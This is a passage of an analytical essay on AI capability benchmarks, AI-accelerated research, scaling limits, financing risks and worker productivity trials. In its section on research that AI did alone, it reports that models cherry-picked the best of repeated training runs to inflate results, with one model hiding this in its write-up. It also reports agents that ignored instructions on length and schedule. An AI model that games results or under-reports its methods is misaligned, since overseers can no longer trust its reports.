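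This objection identifies something that the models do badly, though it doesn't bear on whether AI can find a correct proof. Aaronson reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, found OpenAI's paper on it so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. Explaining the answer is part of most professional work. A lawyer who won every case would still be useful without being able to tell clients why, but an engineer has to be able to explain a bridge design to the safety inspector.

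The objection also applies to economic effects, because solving a famous problem is strong evidence of capability but may have no direct effect on economic output. Aaronson points out that a weaker result from October already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have.

One test in physics is closer to ordinary research. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer to 49. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and the model cost under $3 on average. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, but the model was right and had found errors in the human solutions. Physicists had already chosen the questions and stated them precisely, which can be a large part of research.

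### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours, and the average price was about $630. The agent gets the same written brief and files as the freelancer did and has to produce finished work. Human judges then compare the two versions, and the agent's score is the percentage of projects for which they decide that a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good.

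The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Out of 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 to about 99.

A score of 41.3% still means that the model fails on most projects, but it can be high enough to save money. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a freelancer only if the result is not good enough. Let p be the chance that the AI succeeds. The client saves money on average if

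cost of running the AI + cost of checking its work < p × freelancer's price

For a $630 project, trying AI saves money on average only if running it and checking its work together cost less than about $16 at a success rate of 2.5%, or $260 at 41.3%. A client who can recognise good work in an hour probably had no reason to try AI in 2025 but has one now. This calculation assumes that the AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, and that the delay from a failed attempt costs nothing. It does not help clients who cannot tell good work from bad, which is the problem Frey describes.

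The index also leaves out a good deal of freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require working with the client during the project, such as tutoring, and those whose results take a long time to appear. Each project in the index starts with a complete brief and ends with a set of files.

Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the two models were roughly tied on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They may still differ in how well they do a particular job, because the index averages over very different tests.

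### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled about 170 tasks, most of them in software, and measured or estimated how long each would take a person with the right skills. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results. In a simplified form,

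chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, and the AI may finish much sooner.

The best model in early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks, which left few hard ones to show where it would start to fail. Stronger models have come out since, so the 14.5-hour estimate is a poor guide to the limits of today's best systems.

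A time horizon measured at 50% success can also overstate what a model does reliably. If a model succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, extending the same curve to shorter tasks implies that it reaches 99% only on tasks of about three minutes. That is a long extrapolation, and real models may do better on short tasks than it implies. But an employer who needs 99% reliability should still expect a far shorter horizon than the published one.

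The people METR timed were also mostly newcomers to the code they worked on. On METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a job that takes a newcomer 14.5 hours would take an experienced colleague about 50 minutes to three hours. The measure is therefore a better guide to how well AI replaces a newly arrived contractor than to how well it replaces someone who has been in the job for years.

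### Why a reliable check helps so much

Sceptics object that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify and check. Work with a vague or changing goal rarely gets into a benchmark, because scoring many systems fairly requires giving each the same task and applying the same standard to the answers. AI companies also train their models on checkable tasks, because the check provides feedback during training on whether the model has succeeded. Test results can therefore improve faster than performance on other work.

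A check also lets a model fail many times at little cost. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 attempts, if the attempts are independent. The true gain is smaller because the model may make the same mistake every time. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can pick out the correct proof, and the researcher throws away the rest. Without such a check, somebody has to find the correct answer among 30 that are mostly wrong. In some jobs the failures do harm before anyone can discard them, as they would if a doctor tried 30 treatments on one patient to find the best.

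Checked and unchecked work differ in mathematics too. According to Aaronson, as of 20 November several AI results without a Lean proof had turned out to be wrong, but nobody had needed to retract a result that had one.

It has become harder to argue that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it and that people notice only the successes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replies that people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign long before AI solved it. That is a good reply for this one problem, but the objection is still reasonable for the October results, since OpenAI's model failed on over 90% of the problems it tried.

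The Remote Labor Index also counts against the broader objection. Its scores rose more than sixteenfold, even though no computer program can decide whether an architect's drawing would satisfy a client. This supports Amodei's claim that models trained on tasks that a program can check also improve at other tasks, though developers may also have trained their models on similar freelance work. The index does not test the objection about specification, because every project in it comes with a complete brief.

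### Open-world evaluations

Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors have proposed another way to test AI, the open-world evaluation. An agent attempts one long, realistic task, usually only once, and the testers describe in detail what it did. The researchers think benchmarks are practically impossible for such tasks, partly because of the cost. AI companies already publish many accounts of this kind, but they want independent evaluators to produce more of them, to higher standards.

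A May 2026 post in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* described problems with Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Further down in its account, Google disclosed that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. It did not define what would have counted as human help or say how many attempts it took. In an earlier run, the agents had apparently cheated. Simple operating systems are a common student project, with many versions online, and Google did not report any check for copying. It released neither the code nor the records of the run, so outsiders could not investigate.

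The researchers nevertheless thought the experiment should not be dismissed. They wrote that it adds to "mounting evidence" that agents can make progress for very long periods on certain kinds of task, with little or no human help and without getting stuck or confused. They also praised Google for publishing the exact cost, which many companies leave out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, so they had no obvious motive to be generous.

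Even with better reporting, a single success under this method shows that an agent can do a task but gives very little evidence of how often it will. If an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts, about four in ten evaluators who try it once will see it succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption depends heavily on how reliable agents are. To measure that, evaluators have to repeat the task many times, and one run can cost hundreds of dollars and take days of an expert's time.

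### Which limits have fallen

These results show that language models can do more than repeat or rearrange what people have written. Critics have called the models "stochastic parrots" since 2021, and Aaronson used the phrase in his headline as a joke. A model that only repeated its sources could not have refuted a conjecture that no human had been able to settle. AI is also no longer limited to short tasks. Some of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took professionals several days.

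Acemoglu's division between easy and hard tasks also needs revision, because it required an easy task to have both a reliable measure of success and a simple link between actions and outcomes. Proving the Riemann hypothesis has a perfect measure of success, but the link between a first step and a finished proof is far from simple. A reliable measure may therefore be enough when attempts are cheap. He also expected AI to do hard tasks only as well as an average human. In the Remote Labor Index, where many projects have no simple measure of success, the best model matched or beat a paid professional on two projects in five. Nobody has recalculated his 0.66% on this basis, but his figures for the share of tasks and the saving on each should both be higher.

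His example of a persistent cough is still fair. A doctor has to decide what to ask, may not learn for months whether the diagnosis was right, and is responsible if it was wrong. Neither a proof nor a freelance project tests an AI system on all three.

Doubts about AI's reliability are still justified, but less so than before. The best model fails on nearly three in five freelance projects, compared with a failure rate of 97.5% thirteen months earlier. These failures matter little when a client can quickly reject bad work, but they matter a great deal when nobody notices the error until later.

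The claim about context has held up better. Patel still hired people because they improve with months of correction, and neither the index nor METR's measure tests whether an AI system does. In both, the system starts every task with no memory of earlier work, which is normal for a freelancer but unusual for an employee. Many firms would still find a use for an AI system that did as well as a contractor on the first day and no better after a year, but they would not want to replace their most experienced staff with it.

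Unclear goals are the hardest limit to judge, because evaluators have little data on them. Alpöge chose the direction of the search, and the freelancers' clients had already worked out what they wanted. AI could also be good at working with unclear goals. Alpöge had presumably not specified in advance what Claude suggested late in the Riemann proof. To find out, evaluators would have to include the kind of project that Mazeika and colleagues left out, in which a client starts with only a rough idea and changes it after seeing a draft.

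## Whether progress in AI research will slow down

A limit on today's models matters little if next year's models don't have it. Many sceptics expect improvements to get smaller or more expensive, because bigger training runs help less and less, developers may run short of text, chips and electricity, and investors may lose patience. Optimists answer that AI has begun to do some of the research, and could speed it up by more than these obstacles slow it down.

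### What larger training runs need

Developers train a language model by adjusting it until it predicts its training text as well as possible, and they call the remaining error the loss. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that, roughly,

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the amount of text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No model can get a loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. If developers divide extra computing power optimally between a larger model and more text, ten times as much power removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69, and about 90 times as much removes half of it.

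Sceptics are right that each improvement in AI costs far more than the last, but a small fall in the error rate can make a large difference to a long job. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job without a mistake in 37% of attempts. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, that rises to 61%.

The supply of text is limited too. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, about an eighth of that stock. The text a developer needs grows with the square root of computing power, so the whole stock would support about 70 times the computing power, or roughly four more years of growth if computing power triples every year. Developers can partly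 make up for a shortage of text by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, because nobody has to write an example first. A shortage would therefore slow progress most in work that a computer cannot check.

Electricity may restrict growth sooner. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's report on the projection, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on growth. Suppose AI used 100 of the 485 terawatt-hours, and chips do 40% more work per unit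 of electricity each year. Under the agency's projection, the world's AI computing could then grow about 26-fold in five years, or a little less than double each year. Tripling every year would require 243-fold growth, which the whole industry could not reach on these assumptions, though one company could keep tripling for longer by taking a larger share.

Good ideas also tend to get harder to find. Charles Jones and three other economists calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If the same happens in AI, developers will need more and more research just to keep the present pace. Suppose the efficiency of AI software triples each year and each tripling makes the next one three times as hard. The amount of research then has to triple every year too, and doubling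 the pace would require it to grow ninefold every year. No company can hire people that quickly, so a lasting acceleration would have to come from computing power and AI's own work.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

None of these pressures had slowed the overall trend by late 2026. A single benchmark is a poor guide to a long trend, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models pass nearly all of it. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into one scale by assuming that

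expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still get scores on the same scale if other models were tested on both benchmarks. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

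Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166 in October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record. If the best score had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150, it would have reached about 167 or 168 by November. It actually rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year.

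The points have no fixed meaning outside the tests. A 20-point rise improves a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor whether it starts from 130 or 150, but the rise from 150 could be worth much more or much less to an employer than the rise from 130.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an earlier change of pace. In April the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. The best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, with two to three times the slope. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

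Developers got past one slowdown by finding a new method, and they may do so again. But the gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically during training, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Gains from a single new method could also become harder to get, as gains from larger training runs did.

### METR's study of Anthropic

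Most of the evidence for a continuing acceleration comes from one company. Staff from METR, the group that measures time horizons, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to that month, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

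Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help competitors. The published estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices in the analysis. Including models from every developer lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

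Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from a single jump, with Claude Mythos in April. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading harder to defend. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the important restriction that METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks.

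Even so, a doubling would be remarkable, because it implies a much larger increase in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, calculates the increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows through larger training runs and better software. If each contributes half and training runs grow no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better software in turn needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments get no extra computing power, tripling the pace of software improvement takes nine times (3²) as much work. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten by now, because the easier ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve, but people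 are poor judges of their own speed.

An earlier calculation by Kwa (2026), also of METR, gave a smaller number. It started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If they used to spend half their time on code, and AI helped with nothing else, their total output would rise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may write longer code for the same job, and when Kwa corrected for that with a rough estimate from an older experiment, the factor fell to about two. His central guess was 2.5.

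To get from researchers' output to the pace of research, Kwa used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researchers' work)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, 2.8 times the work gives only 1.8 times the pace, and doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the work. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli uses the same formula to dispute METR's figure of 80%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. If work and computing power both double, the pace doubles too, with far less help from AI. By this estimate, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain its result, but computing power for experiments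 is a separate input. Tadepalli infers what Anthropic bought from its incentives, and a full answer would need the company's records.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment in which researchers randomly gave people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. The task had a clear measure of success, so the result is weak evidence about how much newer models help with choosing what to study.

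### Research projects that AI did alone

Two other groups tested whether AI can carry out a whole research project, and it did badly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent training technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the technique, 3,000 hours each on graphics chips. The models had no internet access and had to invent their own method that beat a strong existing one.

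Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Epoch AI reported 2% for Fable 5 on 7 October, and Owen and Bye wrote in their summary two days later that its technique had failed to improve performance. Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best. Because scores vary by chance, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the true score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up.

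GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while the work was under way, and the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried it but abandoned it after some poor results. Neither fully solved the task. They had trouble carrying out a known idea, so a shortage of new ideas was not the only obstacle.

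In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

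The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their budget for model use. When automatic reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same faults.

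Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the agents broke explicit instructions on length and schedule, which the graders' taste is unlikely to explain. The company Prime Intellect saw something similar when it let agents search for faster ways to train a small model, even though success was easy to measure. Newer models chose and ran experiments much better than weaker ones, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

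### How research can speed up while AI fails alone

METR measured people and AI working together, whereas Epoch AI and Kirgis et al. tested AI working alone. METR also reported that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

A researcher might spend a fifth of the week choosing ideas and judging results. If AI doesn't help with those tasks but makes everything else ten times as fast, the researcher finishes 3.6 times as much work. By Greenblatt's formula, that is enough to double the pace of research. An AI system could therefore produce METR's entire result even if it would fail every test of independent research.

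The speedup in the same example has a limit. Even if the other four fifths took no time, the researcher would finish five times as much, and research would go 2.4 times as fast as before AI. For research to go much faster than that, AI would have to get better at the judgement it lacked in both tests. Those tests are therefore better evidence about how long the acceleration can last than about whether it has happened.

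These results are also ageing, because the models that failed were released before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic uses internal models that outsiders have never tested. Owen and Bye stress that progress on such work has been very fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

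Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

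### Erdil on computing power and experiments

An intelligence explosion would require each better model to produce the next one sooner. Ege Erdil, whose work with Besiroglu defended the possibility of explosive economic growth, thinks this is unlikely soon. In November 2026 he gave it about a 20% chance of happening before 2029. He expects AI to transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work of every kind, which takes a lot of hardware and time.

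Erdil argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that thinking harder cannot replace experiments. Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea will work in a large model until they try it in one, and a large trial uses many chips for weeks. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips would spend most of their time waiting to use them. On this view, past advances in software would have come much more slowly without the growth in computing power.

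How much this matters depends on whether researchers' work can substitute for computing power. In Greenblatt's formula it can to a fair degree, so a hundred times the work with the same chips makes research 12.6 times as fast. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, the formula for slow tasks makes research at most 2.2 times as fast, however much work AI does. It is hard to tell from the historical record which case is right, because AI companies have usually expanded their staff and computing power together.

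Even Greenblatt's more generous formula does not guarantee an explosion. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, research effort grows by a factor of 2^0.55, an increase of 46%. Progress then slows if the next doubling is twice as hard to find, but speeds up if it is only 30% harder. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and a smarter model may also contribute far more than extra copies of the old one.

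Erdil's opponents can point out that researchers test many ideas on small models first, and that AI could choose its experiments more carefully. The supply of computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it currently triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research effort by 64% a year even if people work no faster. Erdil's case is strong against an explosion within months from software alone, on existing chips, but weaker against several years of fast progress while companies keep adding chips. Governments could also use the bottleneck to slow research deliberately, and Tadepalli thinks his result favours rules that limit computing power for research.

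### Whether the money could run out

Chips for research cost more than AI companies earn, so growth in computing power depends on investors and lenders. At the start of 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 to 185 billion and Meta $115 to 135 billion, most of it for AI. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

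In the same story, from late November, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and thought share prices looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Financing is circular when a supplier helps fund its customers. In September 2025, for example, the chip company Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which runs its models on Nvidia's chips. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, and they spread the losses if one company fails.

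Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, has made the fullest case that the AI boom is a bubble. *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025), his paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argued that language models had reached their peak, that more chips and data centres would not lead to AGI, and that a speculative bubble was about to burst. His follow-up, *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (2025), argues that the industry's huge investment in data centres is unlikely to pay for itself. Language models had not peaked in 2025. The best score on the Epoch index has risen by 24 points since GPT-5, and AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis with human help. Storm's financial argument doesn't depend on models having peaked, because a technology can keep improving and still earn less than it cost.

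Frey adds that chips wear out much faster than the railways and fibre-optic cable that earlier booms left behind. Equipment that costs $100 has to earn $4 a year, before interest, to pay for itself over 25 years, but $20 a year if it lasts only five. AI companies therefore have much less time to find customers than railway companies had, and a firm that buys too early may have to replace its chips before demand arrives.

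Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated in spring 2026 that the combined revenue of the leading AI developers, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A company that spends $3 for every $1 it earns would break even in about two and a half years if its costs tripled and its revenue grew 4.7-fold each year. If its revenue only doubled each year while its costs tripled, the gap would widen until investors refused to fund it. Customers will keep paying only if AI is worth the price to them, which is a separate question from whether it raises their profits.

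### What a crash would do to research

The dot-com crash is a good reason not to treat a bubble as evidence against a technology. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015. Amazon's shares lost more than 90%. Yet American online retail sales rose by more than half between 2000 and 2002, and the productivity boom from computers continued into the early 2000s. Investors were right that the internet was important, but misjudged how soon it would make money and for which companies. Chen draws the same distinction in the title of an essay on AI, which includes the words "Even if You Lose Money".

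Cheap leftover cable helped the internet recover after the dot-com crash. Telecommunications companies had laid far more than anyone needed, and after many of them went bankrupt, others bought the capacity for little and used it for years. Used AI chips would also become cheap in a crash, so surviving companies could run existing models at low cost, and firms might then adopt AI faster than before. But the chips would last only a few years, and each new generation of models needs far more of them than the last.

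Losing investors would hurt AI research more than everyday use of AI. Amodei's remark that each model makes money while the company loses it suggests that a developer could respond by selling the models it had and postponing the next one. If its computing power for research stayed level for two years instead of tripling each year, its research effort would be 37% of what it would otherwise have been, according to Greenblatt's formula.

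A fall in share prices alone would not slow AI research. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft earn large profits from other businesses and could keep funding research if their managers still believed in it. Research would slow if lenders and investors withheld money for longer than the existing chips last, or if the large companies cut their spending at the same time. Heavy borrowing makes both more likely, because a company has to pay interest on its bonds even when its chips earn nothing.

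## Controlled experiments on workers who use AI

AI companies can keep paying for research only if customers find their products useful. The most direct way to test whether AI is useful is to give it to some workers, withhold it from others, and compare how much work they do. The first such studies mostly found large gains. But a 2025 trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, although they thought it had sped them up.

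### What random assignment can show

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be misleading, because the keenest programmers may try new tools first and might have been faster anyway. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets AI, the two groups will on average be alike in everything, including skill, enthusiasm and things nobody thought to measure. A difference in results too large to be chance must then come from AI. Some researchers toss the coin for each task instead of each person, so the same people work both with and without AI.

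Companies often won't assign tools at random, but they may introduce them gradually. In a staggered rollout, researchers compare the change in output among workers who have just received a tool with the change over the same months among workers still waiting for it. This works only if the two groups' output would otherwise have changed in the same way, which the researchers have to assume.

Even a perfect experiment measures only the work that people did in it, which may be a small part of their job, as writing press releases may be for a publicist. One worker's gain also may not benefit the firm, for example when a salesperson uses AI to win a customer from a colleague. Experiments can also understate AI's effect, because most last hours or weeks and a firm may need years to reorganise its work.

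### Early studies that found gains

In early 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, economists at MIT, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks like those in their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. A random half could use ChatGPT for the second task. That half took 40% less time than the others, and graders who did not know who had used AI rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most. But the tasks took only about half an hour and required no knowledge of a particular employer.

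Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the staggered rollout of an AI tool to more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. The tool suggested replies during each chat, which the agents could use or ignore. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) puts the average productivity gain at 14 to 15% and the gain for novices at 34%. The tool was trained on past conversations, so beginners could learn the best agents' methods from it, while the best agents had little to learn. Acemoglu averaged these gains with Noy and Zhang's when estimating AI's effect on the whole economy.

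The largest gain came from programming. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 freelancers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 56% less time. Microsoft sells Copilot, owns GitHub and employed some of the researchers.

Later trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company tested a similar tool on 4,867 programmers doing their ordinary jobs. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2026) report that programmers with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

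### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR saw problems with two kinds of programming study. One kind had programmers write a simple web server, which is unlike most software work, and the AI's training data probably included many examples. The other counted the tasks programmers completed in their ordinary jobs, but programmers can split one piece of work into several, so the count can rise even if they do no more work.

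For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers list real tasks before anyone knew which would involve AI. The programmers had contributed for five years on average to large open-source projects, which typically had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each of the 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

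Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the programmers' earlier forecasts suggested that the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that. Nobody had expected a slowdown, and the table shows what each group's figure would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
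|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by the programmers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But none of them did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the two directly and see that AI was slowing them down. Some also said that AI made the work less tiring, which they may have mistaken for working faster.

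#### Why they were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of AI. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and correcting its output.

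Mistaken beliefs about when AI helps are probably an essential part of why the participants were slower. They could always choose not to use it, so access to AI would never have slowed down a programmer who knew when it helped and cared only about speed.

The researchers found evidence against some obvious objections. Participants mostly used leading models, few cheated, and those who kept a familiar editor slowed down too. Other explanations remained open, such as some people using AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. With 16 participants, the study could not show how much each cause contributed.

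Sceptics can fairly cite the trial as evidence that strong benchmark scores do not guarantee faster work, but it does not show that AI slowed programmers in general, even in early 2025. Becker and colleagues thought their results were consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code, where programmers would not have five years of experience to draw on.

### Programmers who refuse to work without AI

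METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original participants and 47 new ones. It again assigned tasks at random, more than 800 in this trial, but paid only $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new participants took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

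The researchers did not trust these numbers, because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. One had avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another said that working without AI felt "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Agents also made time hard to record, since people worked on something else while an agent ran.

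METR (2026) concluded that its estimates were probably too low, but the data can't show by how much. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, submits the seven on which AI saves 6% of the time, and withholds the three on which it would save 60%. The true average saving is then 22%, almost four times the 6% the experiment would measure.

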